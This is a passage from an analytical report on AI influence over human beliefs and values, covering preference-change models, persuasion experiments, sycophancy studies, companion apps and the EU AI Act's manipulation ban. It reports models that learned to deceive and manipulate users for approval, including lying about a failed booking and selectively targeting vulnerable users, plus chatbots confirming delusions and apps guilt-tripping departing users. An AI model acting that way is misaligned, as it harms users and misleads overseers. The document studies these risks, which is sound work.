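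These are toy cases with invented numbers, so they can't show how often a real system would harm anyone. They do show that each objective can fail even if the developer knows exactly what the person would want in every mental state, which is much more than real developers know. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage, without any theory, to help friends whose wishes change.

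### What full mental control adds

Carroll and colleagues do not discuss full mental control, so the following inferences from their model are this report's own. In Bob's case the system can produce only two minds, whereas a system with full mental control could produce any mind a person could have. That wider range makes the permissive objectives more dangerous and the cautious one nearly useless.

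Under real-time reward, the system would look for the mental state that gives the highest scores for the least effort and keep the person in it. The condition in the theorem would almost always hold, since nearly anyone could be changed to be much easier to please. Under final reward, the system would only need to make the person delighted with everything at the last moment, and its treatment of them before then would not affect the reward.

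The cautious objective fails in the opposite way. It permits an action only if the person would not prefer inaction in any mental state the system could produce, so the more states the system can produce, the more likely one of them is to rule the action out. Suppose Taylor's system becomes powerful enough to produce a Taylor who loves being undecided. This Taylor would rather stay stuck than become a cook or a teacher, so neither career passes the test any longer. The system must then leave the real Taylor stuck, even if nobody wants to create the one who loves indecision. Likewise, the system could not help an unwilling addict, because it could produce a version of him who treasures his craving. For almost anything a system might do, some possible person would rather it had done nothing, so the rule would let a system with unlimited power over minds do little or nothing.

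A developer could count only the minds that a person might have without the system. Taylor could then choose a career, but only the tired Diana's opinion would count, and the system would never nudge her. Or the developer could exclude minds that came about in the wrong way, as Ammann's account of legitimate change would suggest. That may well be right, but it relies on a moral judgement that the objective was supposed to make unnecessary.

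A device that could only lift moods would make fewer minds possible, so there would be fewer to object. By this test, a less powerful system may do more good than a more powerful one.

### Training on users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested whether language models would learn to exploit people. They trained models to win approval from users simulated by other language models, in tasks such as therapy-style conversations and booking travel. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when this earned better ratings. For example, a booking assistant could please a customer by saying that a failed booking had gone through.

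In some experiments, only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation. The models learned to identify these users and manipulate them, while treating everyone else properly. This would make the problem easy to miss. If a developer read 50 conversations chosen at random, there would be about a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) that none involved a vulnerable user. The researchers tried adding safety training and using another model to filter out bad answers. These measures helped in some tasks, but in others they backfired and sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

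Because the users were simulated, the study shows what training on approval can teach a model, but not how many real people would fall for it. The models mostly exploited weaknesses that users already had. The system goes further with Bob by creating such a weakness.

A real product had a related problem in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, the episode can't show how much the ratings contributed. But it makes the simulated results harder to dismiss as an effect of using artificial users.

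### Proposals for governing how values change

Two papers from 2026 assume that AI will change what people want, and discuss how to keep the change within acceptable bounds. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose that developers stop treating people's preferences as a fixed target and try to govern how those preferences develop. They want a person's values to stay coherent, rest on good evidence, and be ones she approves of on reflection. They also want limits on manipulation, and want AI's influence to leave people more capable of running their own lives.

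They divide preferences into layers, from passing wants, through practical goals and long-term commitments, to abstract values such as security and kindness. This division helps a developer judge Diana's case. Her wish to stay on the sofa is a passing want, so if being fit is one of her long-term commitments, a nudge serves the deeper preference. The division helps less with Bob's case if his new beliefs become part of how he sees himself.

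Kanwal and Tran also review evidence that asking people what they want partly creates the answer. In a well-known experiment, people viewed a medical treatment more favourably when they heard how many patients survived than when they heard how many died, although the odds were identical. This is a further problem for any system that tries to serve a person's initial wishes, because the developer's questions may have helped to form those wishes.

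Their standards suit systems with limited influence, such as recommenders and chatbots. If a system fully controlled a person's mental states, her coherent values and her approval would not be evidence that a change was acceptable, since the system could have produced both. A better test would be whether her beliefs rested on good evidence, because people outside the system's influence could check that.

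Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study whole populations in which everybody has a personal AI assistant. They represent a user's values at time t as a point V(t), and the assistant's picture of those values as another point M(t). The assistant updates its picture at rate λ:

M(t+1) = (1 − λ)M(t) + λV(t).

The assistant pulls the user's values, V, towards its picture of them, M, by α(M − V). Experience pulls them towards E, the values that best suit current conditions, by w(E − V). Users also influence one another, and their values change a little at random. Since M reflects what the user used to value, a large α slows her adaptation to current conditions.

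An example with invented figures, which leaves out the social and random parts, shows the size of the effect. Suppose V and M are both 0 when conditions suddenly change and E becomes 1. Let w be 0.1. Without an assistant, the user's values reach about 0.65 after ten steps. With α = 0.4 and λ = 0.1, they reach only about 0.28. They would catch up eventually if nothing else changed. But if E keeps moving at a steady speed v, the equations imply that her values settle at a distance

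v(1 + α/λ)/w

behind it. With these figures, that is five times as far behind as without the assistant.

Tomašev and colleagues conclude that assistants should adapt as people's values change, because a fixed strength of alignment can trap individuals and groups in values that no longer suit their circumstances. They also describe a "trust trap" in their model, where people use an assistant more when it matches their values, whether or not those values still work. A user can therefore remain satisfied with her assistant even as the values they share become less suited to her circumstances.

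The model describes accidental lock-in, and its conclusion depends on treating E, the values that suit a society, as the values worth having. Those values may be unjust, and Tomašev and colleagues accept that resisting social change can be a moral duty. The assistant in their equations also only pulls a person back towards her past values. Making the assistant learn faster is a good remedy for that, but it wouldn't help with a system that could move her values in any direction, because the system would be adapting to values it had given her.

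## How far present-day models change beliefs and choices in experiments

A system with a strong incentive to change people may still be bad at it. Researchers usually test how well language models change beliefs by asking people to rate a belief from 0 to 100, chat with a model, and then rate the belief again. Most studies include a comparison group that talks about something else or reads a fixed text, because some people would change their rating even if the model hadn't tried to persuade them.

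### AI against expert human persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared leading models with unusually persuasive people. They ran four preregistered experiments, publishing their plans before collecting data, and gathered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people.

In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal, chatted for about 14 minutes with a human or with a model such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and rated the proposal again. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a human or a model. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics.

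The human persuaders included random crowd workers, professional canvassers and elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The debaters chose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Rise in agreement compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
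|---|---|---|---|
| Random crowd workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The models raised agreement by about 13 points. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the models' average. Among participants who opposed a proposal at the start, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of human persuaders.

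The debaters spent eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them which of their conversations had worked and what the model would have written in their place. They then made about 50% more factual claims, but their gain of one point could have been due to chance.

The models' main advantage was speed. They replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. In the second experiment, the researchers made some models write messages of human length and wait about a minute and a half before sending them. These models were no more persuasive than the coached debaters. They also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, groups that made more claims tended to persuade more.

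Participants also enjoyed conversations with the slowed-down model less and felt less understood, so the experiment cannot show that the number of claims alone made the difference. But their ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned fell most, which supports the researchers' explanation.

Inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones, and participants who heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up. This makes the models' influence hard to classify, because offering facts is the standard example of rational persuasion, but few people could check 37 claims in 14 minutes. If false claims persuade as well as true ones, the persuasion can't come from listeners scrutinizing the claims and finding them sound.

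The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting each participant give Save the Children any part of a £1 bonus. It compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a control group, people who had talked to the model gave about 21p more on average, and those who had talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more. The money was real, but someone who gives away part of an unexpected pound may not agree to a monthly payment. The canvassers also had to type, and might have done better face to face.

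### How often a model manipulates and how well it works

Hackenburg and colleagues told their models to persuade people with information, while Akbulut and colleagues sometimes told Gemini 3 Pro to manipulate people. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish a model's propensity (how often it uses manipulative techniques) from its efficacy (how much people change after talking to it).

Their nine studies covered public policy, investment and health in Britain, the United States and India. One group of participants talked to a model instructed to use manipulative cues such as guilt, fear and false urgency. A second group talked to a model that had the same hidden goal but was instructed not to deceive anyone. The third group turned over cards with arguments that favoured one side, so the studies measured how much more a conversation influences people than one-sided written arguments do.

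The researchers counted a belief as strengthened if someone moved further in the direction they already leaned, and as flipped if they crossed the midpoint to the model's side. They then asked participants to act. For example, those who had discussed a policy could sign a petition or give part of a $3 bonus to a campaign group, and those who had discussed investments could stake a bonus on the plan they had just made. The group and the funds were fictitious, and the researchers told participants this afterwards.

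In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative cue when it was told to manipulate people, and 8.8% when it was not. With or without those instructions, the model did better than the cards at strengthening and flipping beliefs about policy and at getting people to sign petitions, and the instructions made no significant difference to these results. The model did not significantly increase donations in either case.

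On investments, both versions of the model outperformed the cards at changing beliefs and at getting people to stake their bonus. The instructions to manipulate helped only with strengthening beliefs people already held. On health, the manipulative version flipped more beliefs than the cards did, but the other version was worse than the cards at strengthening existing beliefs, and neither had a significant effect on behaviour. The health cards were unusually persuasive and so harder to outperform, perhaps because they looked like reviews by other users.

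Some cues may even make persuasion less effective. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, while maligning opponents and casting doubt on the participant's surroundings were associated with more. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons.

### Conversations with a hidden aim

People often ask chatbots for everyday advice without expecting an argument. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, had 1,035 people in Britain and the United States ask GPT-4o questions such as whether to start investing. In some conversations the model had a harmful hidden aim, such as encouraging risky investments, and in others a benign one. Two further groups talked to a model with no hidden aim. The researchers also varied whether the model had a profile of the person.

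Participants' ratings changed by an average of 15.7 points in absolute terms, and the figure was almost the same in a smaller study with Gemini 2.5 Flash. An absolute change ignores direction, so if one person goes from 40 to 60 and another from 60 to 40, each has changed by 20 points even though their average opinion is the same as before. The 15.7-point average also includes participants whose model had no hidden aim.

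The net change was much smaller. Shen and colleagues report a standardised effect of 0.148, which is roughly 3 points given a standard deviation of about 22. That figure may understate the models' influence, because the harmful and benign aims could push people in opposite directions. A harmful aim about doubled the odds that someone moved towards the harmful belief, which is better evidence of steering than the 15.7 points.

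The researchers also asked language models to predict each participant's final rating from the first rating and the whole conversation. GPT-4o did best, but its predictions accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in how much people changed (a correlation of 0.46), and its typical error was about 20 points. Adding details of the person's background and personality did not consistently improve the predictions. They are far too poor for a controller to rely on, even though the models had read the whole conversation.

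### Telling people about the tactics

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested whether people resist manipulation better if they can see what a model is doing. They had 488 Americans ask for advice from a version of Gemini with a harmful hidden aim. After the model's third reply, 238 of them saw a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, labels marked manipulative replies, and these participants could click to see which phrase was manipulative, how it might be influencing them and what hidden aim it might serve.

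On average, people without the warnings moved 15.3 points towards the model's aim, and people with them moved 3.3 points. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 8 to 16 points, so the warnings almost certainly helped.

The 15.3 points are harder to interpret, because nobody in the study talked to an honest chatbot. Participants also chose from topics they had rated low, and unusually low ratings tend to rise when people answer again. Both groups chose topics this way, so this cannot explain the difference between them. Some people who were warned may have understated how far they had moved, since few people like to admit that a chatbot they know to be manipulative has swayed them.

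A company could not easily add this defence to an ordinary chatbot. The labels were accurate because the researchers made the model choose a tactic before it wrote each reply, and showed people that choice. A real manipulator would not reveal its tactics. When the researchers tried to detect the tactics from the text alone, their software hardly agreed with two human judges, who agreed only moderately with each other.

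Labelling messages as AI-generated is much easier, but Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research that found labels did not make messages less persuasive. The warnings may have worked because they revealed the model's aim and methods. Even so, about 40% of the messages sent by people in the warned group showed no resistance, and these people's intention to act on the advice fell less than their opinion of the model's ethics.

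### How long the effects last

Smith's and Shen's teams measured beliefs only once after the conversation, in the same session. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study that Hackenburg also led, followed up with its British participants a month later. By then, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

The longest follow-up comes from the comparison with expert humans. In September 2026, 2,782 participants from the first three experiments rated the same proposals again, five to ten months after their conversations. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers gave its participants a new £1 bonus and detected no effect from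 either the model or the canvassers.

The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, but it is still the best evidence on how long political persuasion by AI lasts. It suggests that a single conversation has only a small lasting effect. It also counters the objection that participants in such experiments merely say what they think the researchers want to hear, since they would be unlikely to keep doing so for ten months.

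Some other effects have faded less, at least over shorter periods. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in 2024 that a short conversation with a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth, and that the reduction lasted at least two months. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) describes a study of 400 people in which a conversation with an AI made participants more intellectually humble than a control group, a difference that was the same size two weeks later. Neither study shows what would remain after ten months, so they do not contradict the finding that changes in political opinion later faded.

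### How these results compare with control

An average can hide how unevenly people respond. In Smith and colleagues' unwarned group, the average shift was 15.3 points and the standard deviation was 25, so people varied by more than the typical person moved. If the shifts followed a normal distribution, the proportion who did not move towards the model's aim would be

P(shift ≤ 0) = Φ((0 − 15.3) ÷ 25) = Φ(−0.61) ≈ 27%,

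where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. About 8% would move more than 50 points.

Real shifts may be more uneven than that. This invented group of 100 people has almost the same average and standard deviation, 15 and 25.2:

| Number of people | Shift towards the model's aim (points) |
|---|---|
| 10 | −20 |
| 45 | 0 |
| 25 | +20 |
| 20 | +60 |

Here 55 of the 100 people either keep their original rating or move away from the model's aim, and 20 of the 100 account for most of the average change. Shen and colleagues found a median change close to zero, which suggests many people in their study barely changed. Under full mental control, everyone would end at the rating the controller chose.

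In reliability, these models are closer to an advertisement than to a sedative, though they are much more persuasive than most advertisements. The same model can argue about topics as different as taxes and supplements. But most of the beliefs in these experiments were ones people could change without changing much else about themselves, and no experiment tried to end an attachment such as love for a spouse.

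People could also resist. Hackenburg's participants could end the conversation after two exchanges. In Smith's study, those who argued back tended to be persuaded less, although this may be because people who are hard to persuade argue more. The models come closest to control on the scale of knowledge, because participants often did not know what the model was trying to achieve or whether its claims were true.

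### Reasons for alarm and reasons for doubt

Small effects can matter a lot when one system talks to many people. Hundreds of millions of people already use chatbots each week. If a model talked to ten million voters and changed one vote in a hundred, it would change 100,000 votes. Human canvassers work for rival causes, so their efforts partly cancel out, but a company whose model everyone used could push all its users the same way, for instance by choosing which positions the model argued for.

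Models have also become more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues note that early AI systems were no more persuasive than people on average, and that a system built to debate could not match professional debaters. The improvement may not continue at the same rate. If models outperform people by supplying more information faster, they may already be close to the limit of what people can read.

Personalisation is a weaker reason for alarm than many people suppose. Akbulut and colleagues describe the evidence as conflicting. Sandra Matz and others found that messages tailored to a person's psychology were more persuasive, while Hackenburg's 2025 study found that tailoring made only a small difference. But these studies gave models limited information about strangers, and an assistant with years of information about its user might be more persuasive.

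Repetition could matter more. Suppose a monthly conversation moves a woman 10 points each time, and 40% of her accumulated shift survives until the next one. She will have moved 10 points after the first conversation, 14 after the second and 15.6 after the third, but she can never move more than 10 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 17 points. If she talked to the chatbot every day, much less of the shift would fade between conversations, so the limit would be far higher. But the same arguments might persuade her less once she had heard them twenty times.

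Little is known yet about which of these is closer to the truth. *Talk2AI* (2026) provides a dataset of over 30,000 conversational turns, with measures of persuasion after each session, that should help researchers find out. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025) reports a different effect of repetition. People who used an AI to help them tell true information from false became less accurate over four weeks at judging new items without it. People who come to depend on a model's judgement may find it harder to notice when the model is wrong.

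The experiments may also exaggerate what models can do in ordinary life. Researchers paid participants to spend 15 minutes reading arguments on a subject they might otherwise have ignored. Few people would give a political chatbot that much attention without being paid, and those who did would also hear from friends, newspapers and rival chatbots. Smith and colleagues chose belief statements that had shifted a lot in Shen's study, so their results probably do not represent beliefs in general. On the other hand, ethical rules kept all the researchers from trying to do serious harm, but would not restrain a real manipulator.

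The evidence supports worries about AI swaying public opinion more than worries about mind control. A campaign can win a close election by changing one vote in a hundred, no matter whose, but the same method would usually fail to change a particular voter's mind.

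## What present-day models do to feelings and judgement in ordinary use

Unlike participants in persuasion experiments, ordinary users choose their own topics, and usually nobody has told the model to change their minds. They may still come away with a false belief, or send a message they later regret. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, between 12 and 19 December 2025 to find out how often this happens. Two of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic.

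### Distorted beliefs, value judgements and actions

Sharma and colleagues call a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements don't reflect her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. Their example is a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might lead her to believe that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure her into putting economic needs first when that isn't her own view. Or it might draft a public comment for her that doesn't reflect what she thinks.

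A transcript seldom reveals someone's values, so the researchers mainly measured whether a conversation had the potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. One Claude model filtered out conversations where such distortion hardly arises, such as requests for help with coding. Another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". A conversation was rated severe for beliefs if Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information, for value judgements if the user systematically handed over her moral judgement to Claude, and for actions if she left many decisions across her life to Claude. The researchers also looked for signs that distortion had happened, such as a user saying she regretted taking Claude's advice.

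Anthropic gives the rates of severe potential in its summary of the study. The ratings in the last two columns come from a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations in which users clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button.

| What may be distorted | Severe potential | Signs that it happened | Ratings where there was moderate or severe potential | Ratings where there were signs that it happened |
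|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | About 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | None found | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | About 1 in 5,600 | Above average | Below average |

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software. The risk was also higher when users seemed to be in distress or strongly attached to Claude.

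Rates as low as 1 in 1,300 are sensitive to small errors. That rate represents about 1,150 conversations, and if the model had wrongly rated just one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, about 750 of them would be mistakes. Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but "moderate" and "severe" are only one level apart. The filter also discarded about a tenth of the relevant conversations. Because of these two kinds of error, the true rates could be higher or lower.

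Some users had apparently acted on false beliefs that Claude had confirmed. They had come to believe in conspiracies or secret surveillance, and told Claude things like "you've opened my eyes". Some then ended relationships or sent confrontational messages, and most kept their false beliefs. Other users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". This evidence comes from what users typed, not from interviews.

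The researchers found no confirmed case of distorted value judgement, but their method could easily miss one. They saw each conversation on its own, so they could detect a distortion only if the user recognised it and told Claude before the conversation ended. Suppose a woman leaves her husband after Claude calls him toxic. She might realise a year later that she had cared more about the marriage than Claude's advice allowed for, but she would have no reason to go back and say so. Or she might never realise, because she would be judging her decision by values that the advice had changed. The same method flagged some cases in the separate sample of rated conversations, which is another reason not to conclude that such distortion never happens.

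### What the ratings can and cannot reveal

Users gave more thumbs-up than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, whichever kind it was. Ratings fell below average where value judgements or actions seemed to have been distorted, partly because the researchers treated regret as one of the signs of this. People who had adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations well.

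A person who believes something false doesn't know she has anything to complain about, so her thumbs-up is poor evidence that Claude served her well. This is true even though Claude has nothing like full control of her mind. A company that relied on ratings might learn about messages that had backfired, but probably not about the false beliefs.

The ratings have other weaknesses. Few users give them, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how users would have rated a more careful answer. Potentially distorting conversations became more common in this sample between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues can't say why. Users may have begun to confide more, or, as the models improved, they may have had fewer ordinary errors to report.

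Companies that train models on human feedback often use a preference model, which predicts which answers people will like. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's on prompts designed to tempt Claude into disempowering answers. They had Claude write up to 32 answers to each prompt and used the preference model to pick one. The picked answers were disempowering about as often as answers picked without it. So training with this preference model would probably not make the problem much worse, but it would not correct it either.

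### Flattering answers

The most common way Claude risked distorting users' beliefs was by agreeing too readily with what they already thought. Sharma and colleagues only observed these conversations, so they can't show that the agreement changed anyone's mind. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of such agreement by experiment.

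Researchers gave 11 models requests for personal advice and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more than people did. They also gave the models posts from an online forum where readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of these cases.

The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a model, randomly assigning each person to a flattering or a non-flattering version. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise mend the relationship. They also trusted the model more, thought its answers were better and were keener to use it again. The effects were larger in a second experiment, where 804 people read invented disputes and imagined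 themselves in them.

The researchers assigned the versions at random, so the difference between them must have caused these results. But everyone received advice from a model, so the experiments can't show how much of the effect came from flattery making people surer of themselves and how much came from the other version making them less sure. The researchers also measured only what people intended to do, so nobody knows how many apologies were never made. One possible explanation for the effect is that the flattering version mentioned the other person in the dispute less often.

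### Attachment and loneliness

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether a friendlier model makes people more attached to it. They altered a model's internal activity to produce five versions, from cold and formal to warm and inclined to talk about its supposed feelings. They assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

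Compared with the colder versions, the warmer ones made people about 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended, and about 6 points keener to seek AI companionship in future. People found them 11 points more engaging in the first session but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. The warmer versions also improved people's mood slightly more after each conversation, though this benefit shrank too. After four weeks, they had made no detectable difference to people's emotional health or social lives.

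About 23% of participants came to want the model more while liking it less, a pattern that Kirk and colleagues treat as an early sign of dependence. Having emotional conversations with a warmer version led to roughly one extra case of this pattern for every 11 people. The pattern is a trend in questionnaire answers over a month, which is well short of a diagnosis of addiction. But the researchers assigned both the version and the topic at random, so the evidence that these features cause attachment is strong.

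The evidence on loneliness is weaker. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to different kinds of topic. Those who used it longer each day ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, and saw other people less. But participants chose how long to talk, so becoming lonelier may have led some of them to use it more. Because everyone in the study used a chatbot, the researchers also can't tell whether it caused the slight overall fall in loneliness. The average participant used it for just over five minutes a day, so the results reveal little about people who talk to a companion for hours.

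Similar doubts apply to studies of companion apps. According to *Disrupted Companionship* (2026), people with fewer friends offline are more likely to use a chatbot mainly for company, and people who use one this way tend to have lower well-being. Isolation could explain both the use and the lower well-being. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained use predicts lower well-being because people spend less time with others. This explanation is plausible, but use could also predict lower well-being if people were already withdrawing from their friends.

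Chatbots can also help. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an experiment in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube did, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another experiment, daily texting with a randomly chosen person helped more than texting with a chatbot, although the human pairs had first met briefly in person. In a third study, students given an AI companion designed to support well-being felt better after six weeks than students who had not received it.

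AI advice seems to affect what people do more than how they feel. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,302 people in Britain. Among those who discussed a personal matter such as their health with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, well-being did not improve, although 75% later reported following its advice. But in an experiment cited in *Tailored to you* (2026), few people adopted moral advice that an AI had justified badly.

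### Apps that ask users to stay

Some companion apps try to keep people talking after they say goodbye. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six popular apps by having GPT-4o play the user, chat briefly and then say it had to go. The apps answered 37% of 1,200 such farewells with an emotional appeal, such as asking "You're leaving already?" to make the user feel guilty, or offering to show the user a selfie.

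The researchers then tested these tactics on 3,300 American adults in controlled chats. The tactics increased what people did after saying goodbye, such as sending further messages, by up to 14 times. People usually stop after saying goodbye, so even this increase may mean only a few more messages. People stayed out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. The tactics also made them feel manipulated and more inclined to give up the app.

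These experiments show that the appeals make people stay longer, but they can't show how the appeals affect someone who has confided in the same companion for a year. That person might find them harder to refuse, or might have learned to ignore them. It is also unclear from the replies whether a developer wrote them into the app or a model learned them in training.

### Delusions

Long conversations with chatbots may also feed delusions, a problem sometimes called "AI psychosis". Sharma and colleagues cite a 2025 article by Østergaard and others that links the two. Suppose a doctor reports that a patient became convinced, over weeks of talking to a chatbot, that strangers were following him, and that the chatbot had told him he was right. Suppose the patient had also been sleeping very little, which can itself contribute to psychosis.

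A case report can show that a chatbot encouraged a patient's delusion, but not that the patient would have stayed well without the chatbot. Over 800 million people use ChatGPT each week. If one in 10,000 of them became deluded in a year for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT, that would be over 80,000 people, and many of them would probably discuss their beliefs with it.

The conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied suggest how a chatbot could make a delusion worse. Some users suspected that someone was persecuting them, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED" and treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof. These users then returned with larger suspicions, often over 30 or more exchanges. Other users believed they were prophets or divine beings, and Claude agreed. It seldom suggested seeing a professional. A psychiatrist would worry if a patient's friend behaved like this,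 so it is reasonable to think that a chatbot can aggravate a delusion that has already begun. It is much less certain that chatbots often cause delusions in people who would otherwise have had none.

### Whether any of this is control

None of this comes close to full mental control. Most of the conversations had no visible effect of this kind, the average effects in the experiments were modest, and users could always close the app. A controller also chooses which mental state to produce, but when Claude confirmed that a man's neighbours were spying on him, he had supplied the belief himself. A flattering assistant would probably also have agreed if he had been convinced that his neighbours were exceptionally good people.

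Anthropic similarly concludes that users gave up their judgement voluntarily and that Claude did not override it. Users asked questions like "am I wrong?" or told Claude to write a message for them, and usually accepted the result without argument. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, but the transcripts largely support it.

However, people who choose to ask a question have not agreed to every effect the answer has on them. A woman who asks whether her boyfriend is manipulative has agreed to hear an opinion. If she thinks that opinion is independent when the model is mostly repeating her own, she does not understand what she has agreed to, and by the usual standards of consent her choice does little to excuse the result. A man who knows that his chatbot flatters him, and wants some encouragement before a job interview, has much less reason to complain.

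People also have good reasons to defer to others. Sharma and colleagues accept this and give the example of a patient who relies on a doctor. An assistant that refused to give any opinion on relationships could leave someone in an abusive one without the help she had asked for. In the worst cases, Claude seems to have been wrong to be certain about people it knew only from one side's description.

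The companion apps come closer to control, because their replies push towards a particular result after the user has said she wants something else. But their influence is weak, more like that of a host who keeps refilling a guest's glass than that of the psychologists who implanted Chuck's values in Sally.

### Influence that nobody intends

No engineer wanted a man to believe that his neighbours were spying on him. If a model learned to flatter because people rewarded it for agreeing with them, nobody chose his belief for him. His case may therefore seem to resemble Natalie's. A freak electromagnetic storm changed her values, and she lost something important, but nobody wronged her.

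Unlike the storm, the model has a maker who could have tested it. That maker is like a landlord whose boiler leaks carbon monoxide. He didn't mean to harm his tenants, but they have a complaint against him if he didn't have the boiler serviced. The strength of the complaint depends on what he knew, what he could have found out and how easily he could have fixed it. A company that had no reason to suspect that its model confirmed delusions would have a fair excuse. Anthropic, to its credit, has measured the problem and published the results, so it can no longer claim to be surprised by such cases.

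A company could also say that it foresees a few false beliefs but doesn't intend them, and accepts them as a side effect of a useful product. That defence would be reasonable if the remaining cases were hard to prevent, but much weaker if the company kept the flattery because users came back for it.

So influence that nobody intends can wrong a person, but usually not in the way that deliberate control does. Sally can object that other people decided what she would value, while the man who fears his neighbours can object that a company took too little care over how its product would affect his judgement. The company might answer him by showing that it took every reasonable precaution, but no amount of care would have excused Sally's psychologists. If a company discovered that a feature of its app made users feel guilty for leaving, and kept it because it stopped them from leaving, their complaint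 would be much more like Sally's.

People might also object to the power companies have over them. Kirk and colleagues were able to make people more attached to a model by adjusting its warmth, and a company can make a similar change for millions of users overnight. De Freitas and colleagues note that when the companion app Replika removed its erotic role-play, some users reacted as if they were grieving. Presumably the company didn't want to cause grief, but its users had no say in the decision. On Pettit's theory of freedom, this dependence gives users grounds for complaint even if the company never tries to manipulate anyone. Casual users can protect themselves by switching to a rival chatbot, but the most attached users would find that hardest.

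## What law and company policy forbid

Someone whose mind a chatbot has changed may have a moral complaint against its maker but no legal one. In the European Union, whether they have a legal complaint depends largely on Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, which bans some kinds of manipulation by AI. Other countries have passed narrower laws on brain data or companion chatbots, and developers have written their own rules.

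### The European Union's ban on manipulation

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025 to anyone who sells, supplies or uses an AI system in the EU. A system breaks the ban only if it uses a forbidden kind of technique, the technique materially distorts someone's behaviour, and the distortion causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The Act forbids subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" and deceptive techniques without defining any of them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, explain how it interprets them. Subliminal techniques work without the person's awareness, like an image that flashes past too quickly to notice. Manipulative techniques undermine free choice, often by exploiting biases or emotional weaknesses. A technique can count as manipulative even if the person is aware of it but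 can't resist it. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information.

The ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation, despite the word "purposefully". The Commission accepts that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the first proposal covered only subliminal techniques and intended effects, and later amendments widened it. A company still has a defence if the manipulation was incidental and the company took suitable precautions.

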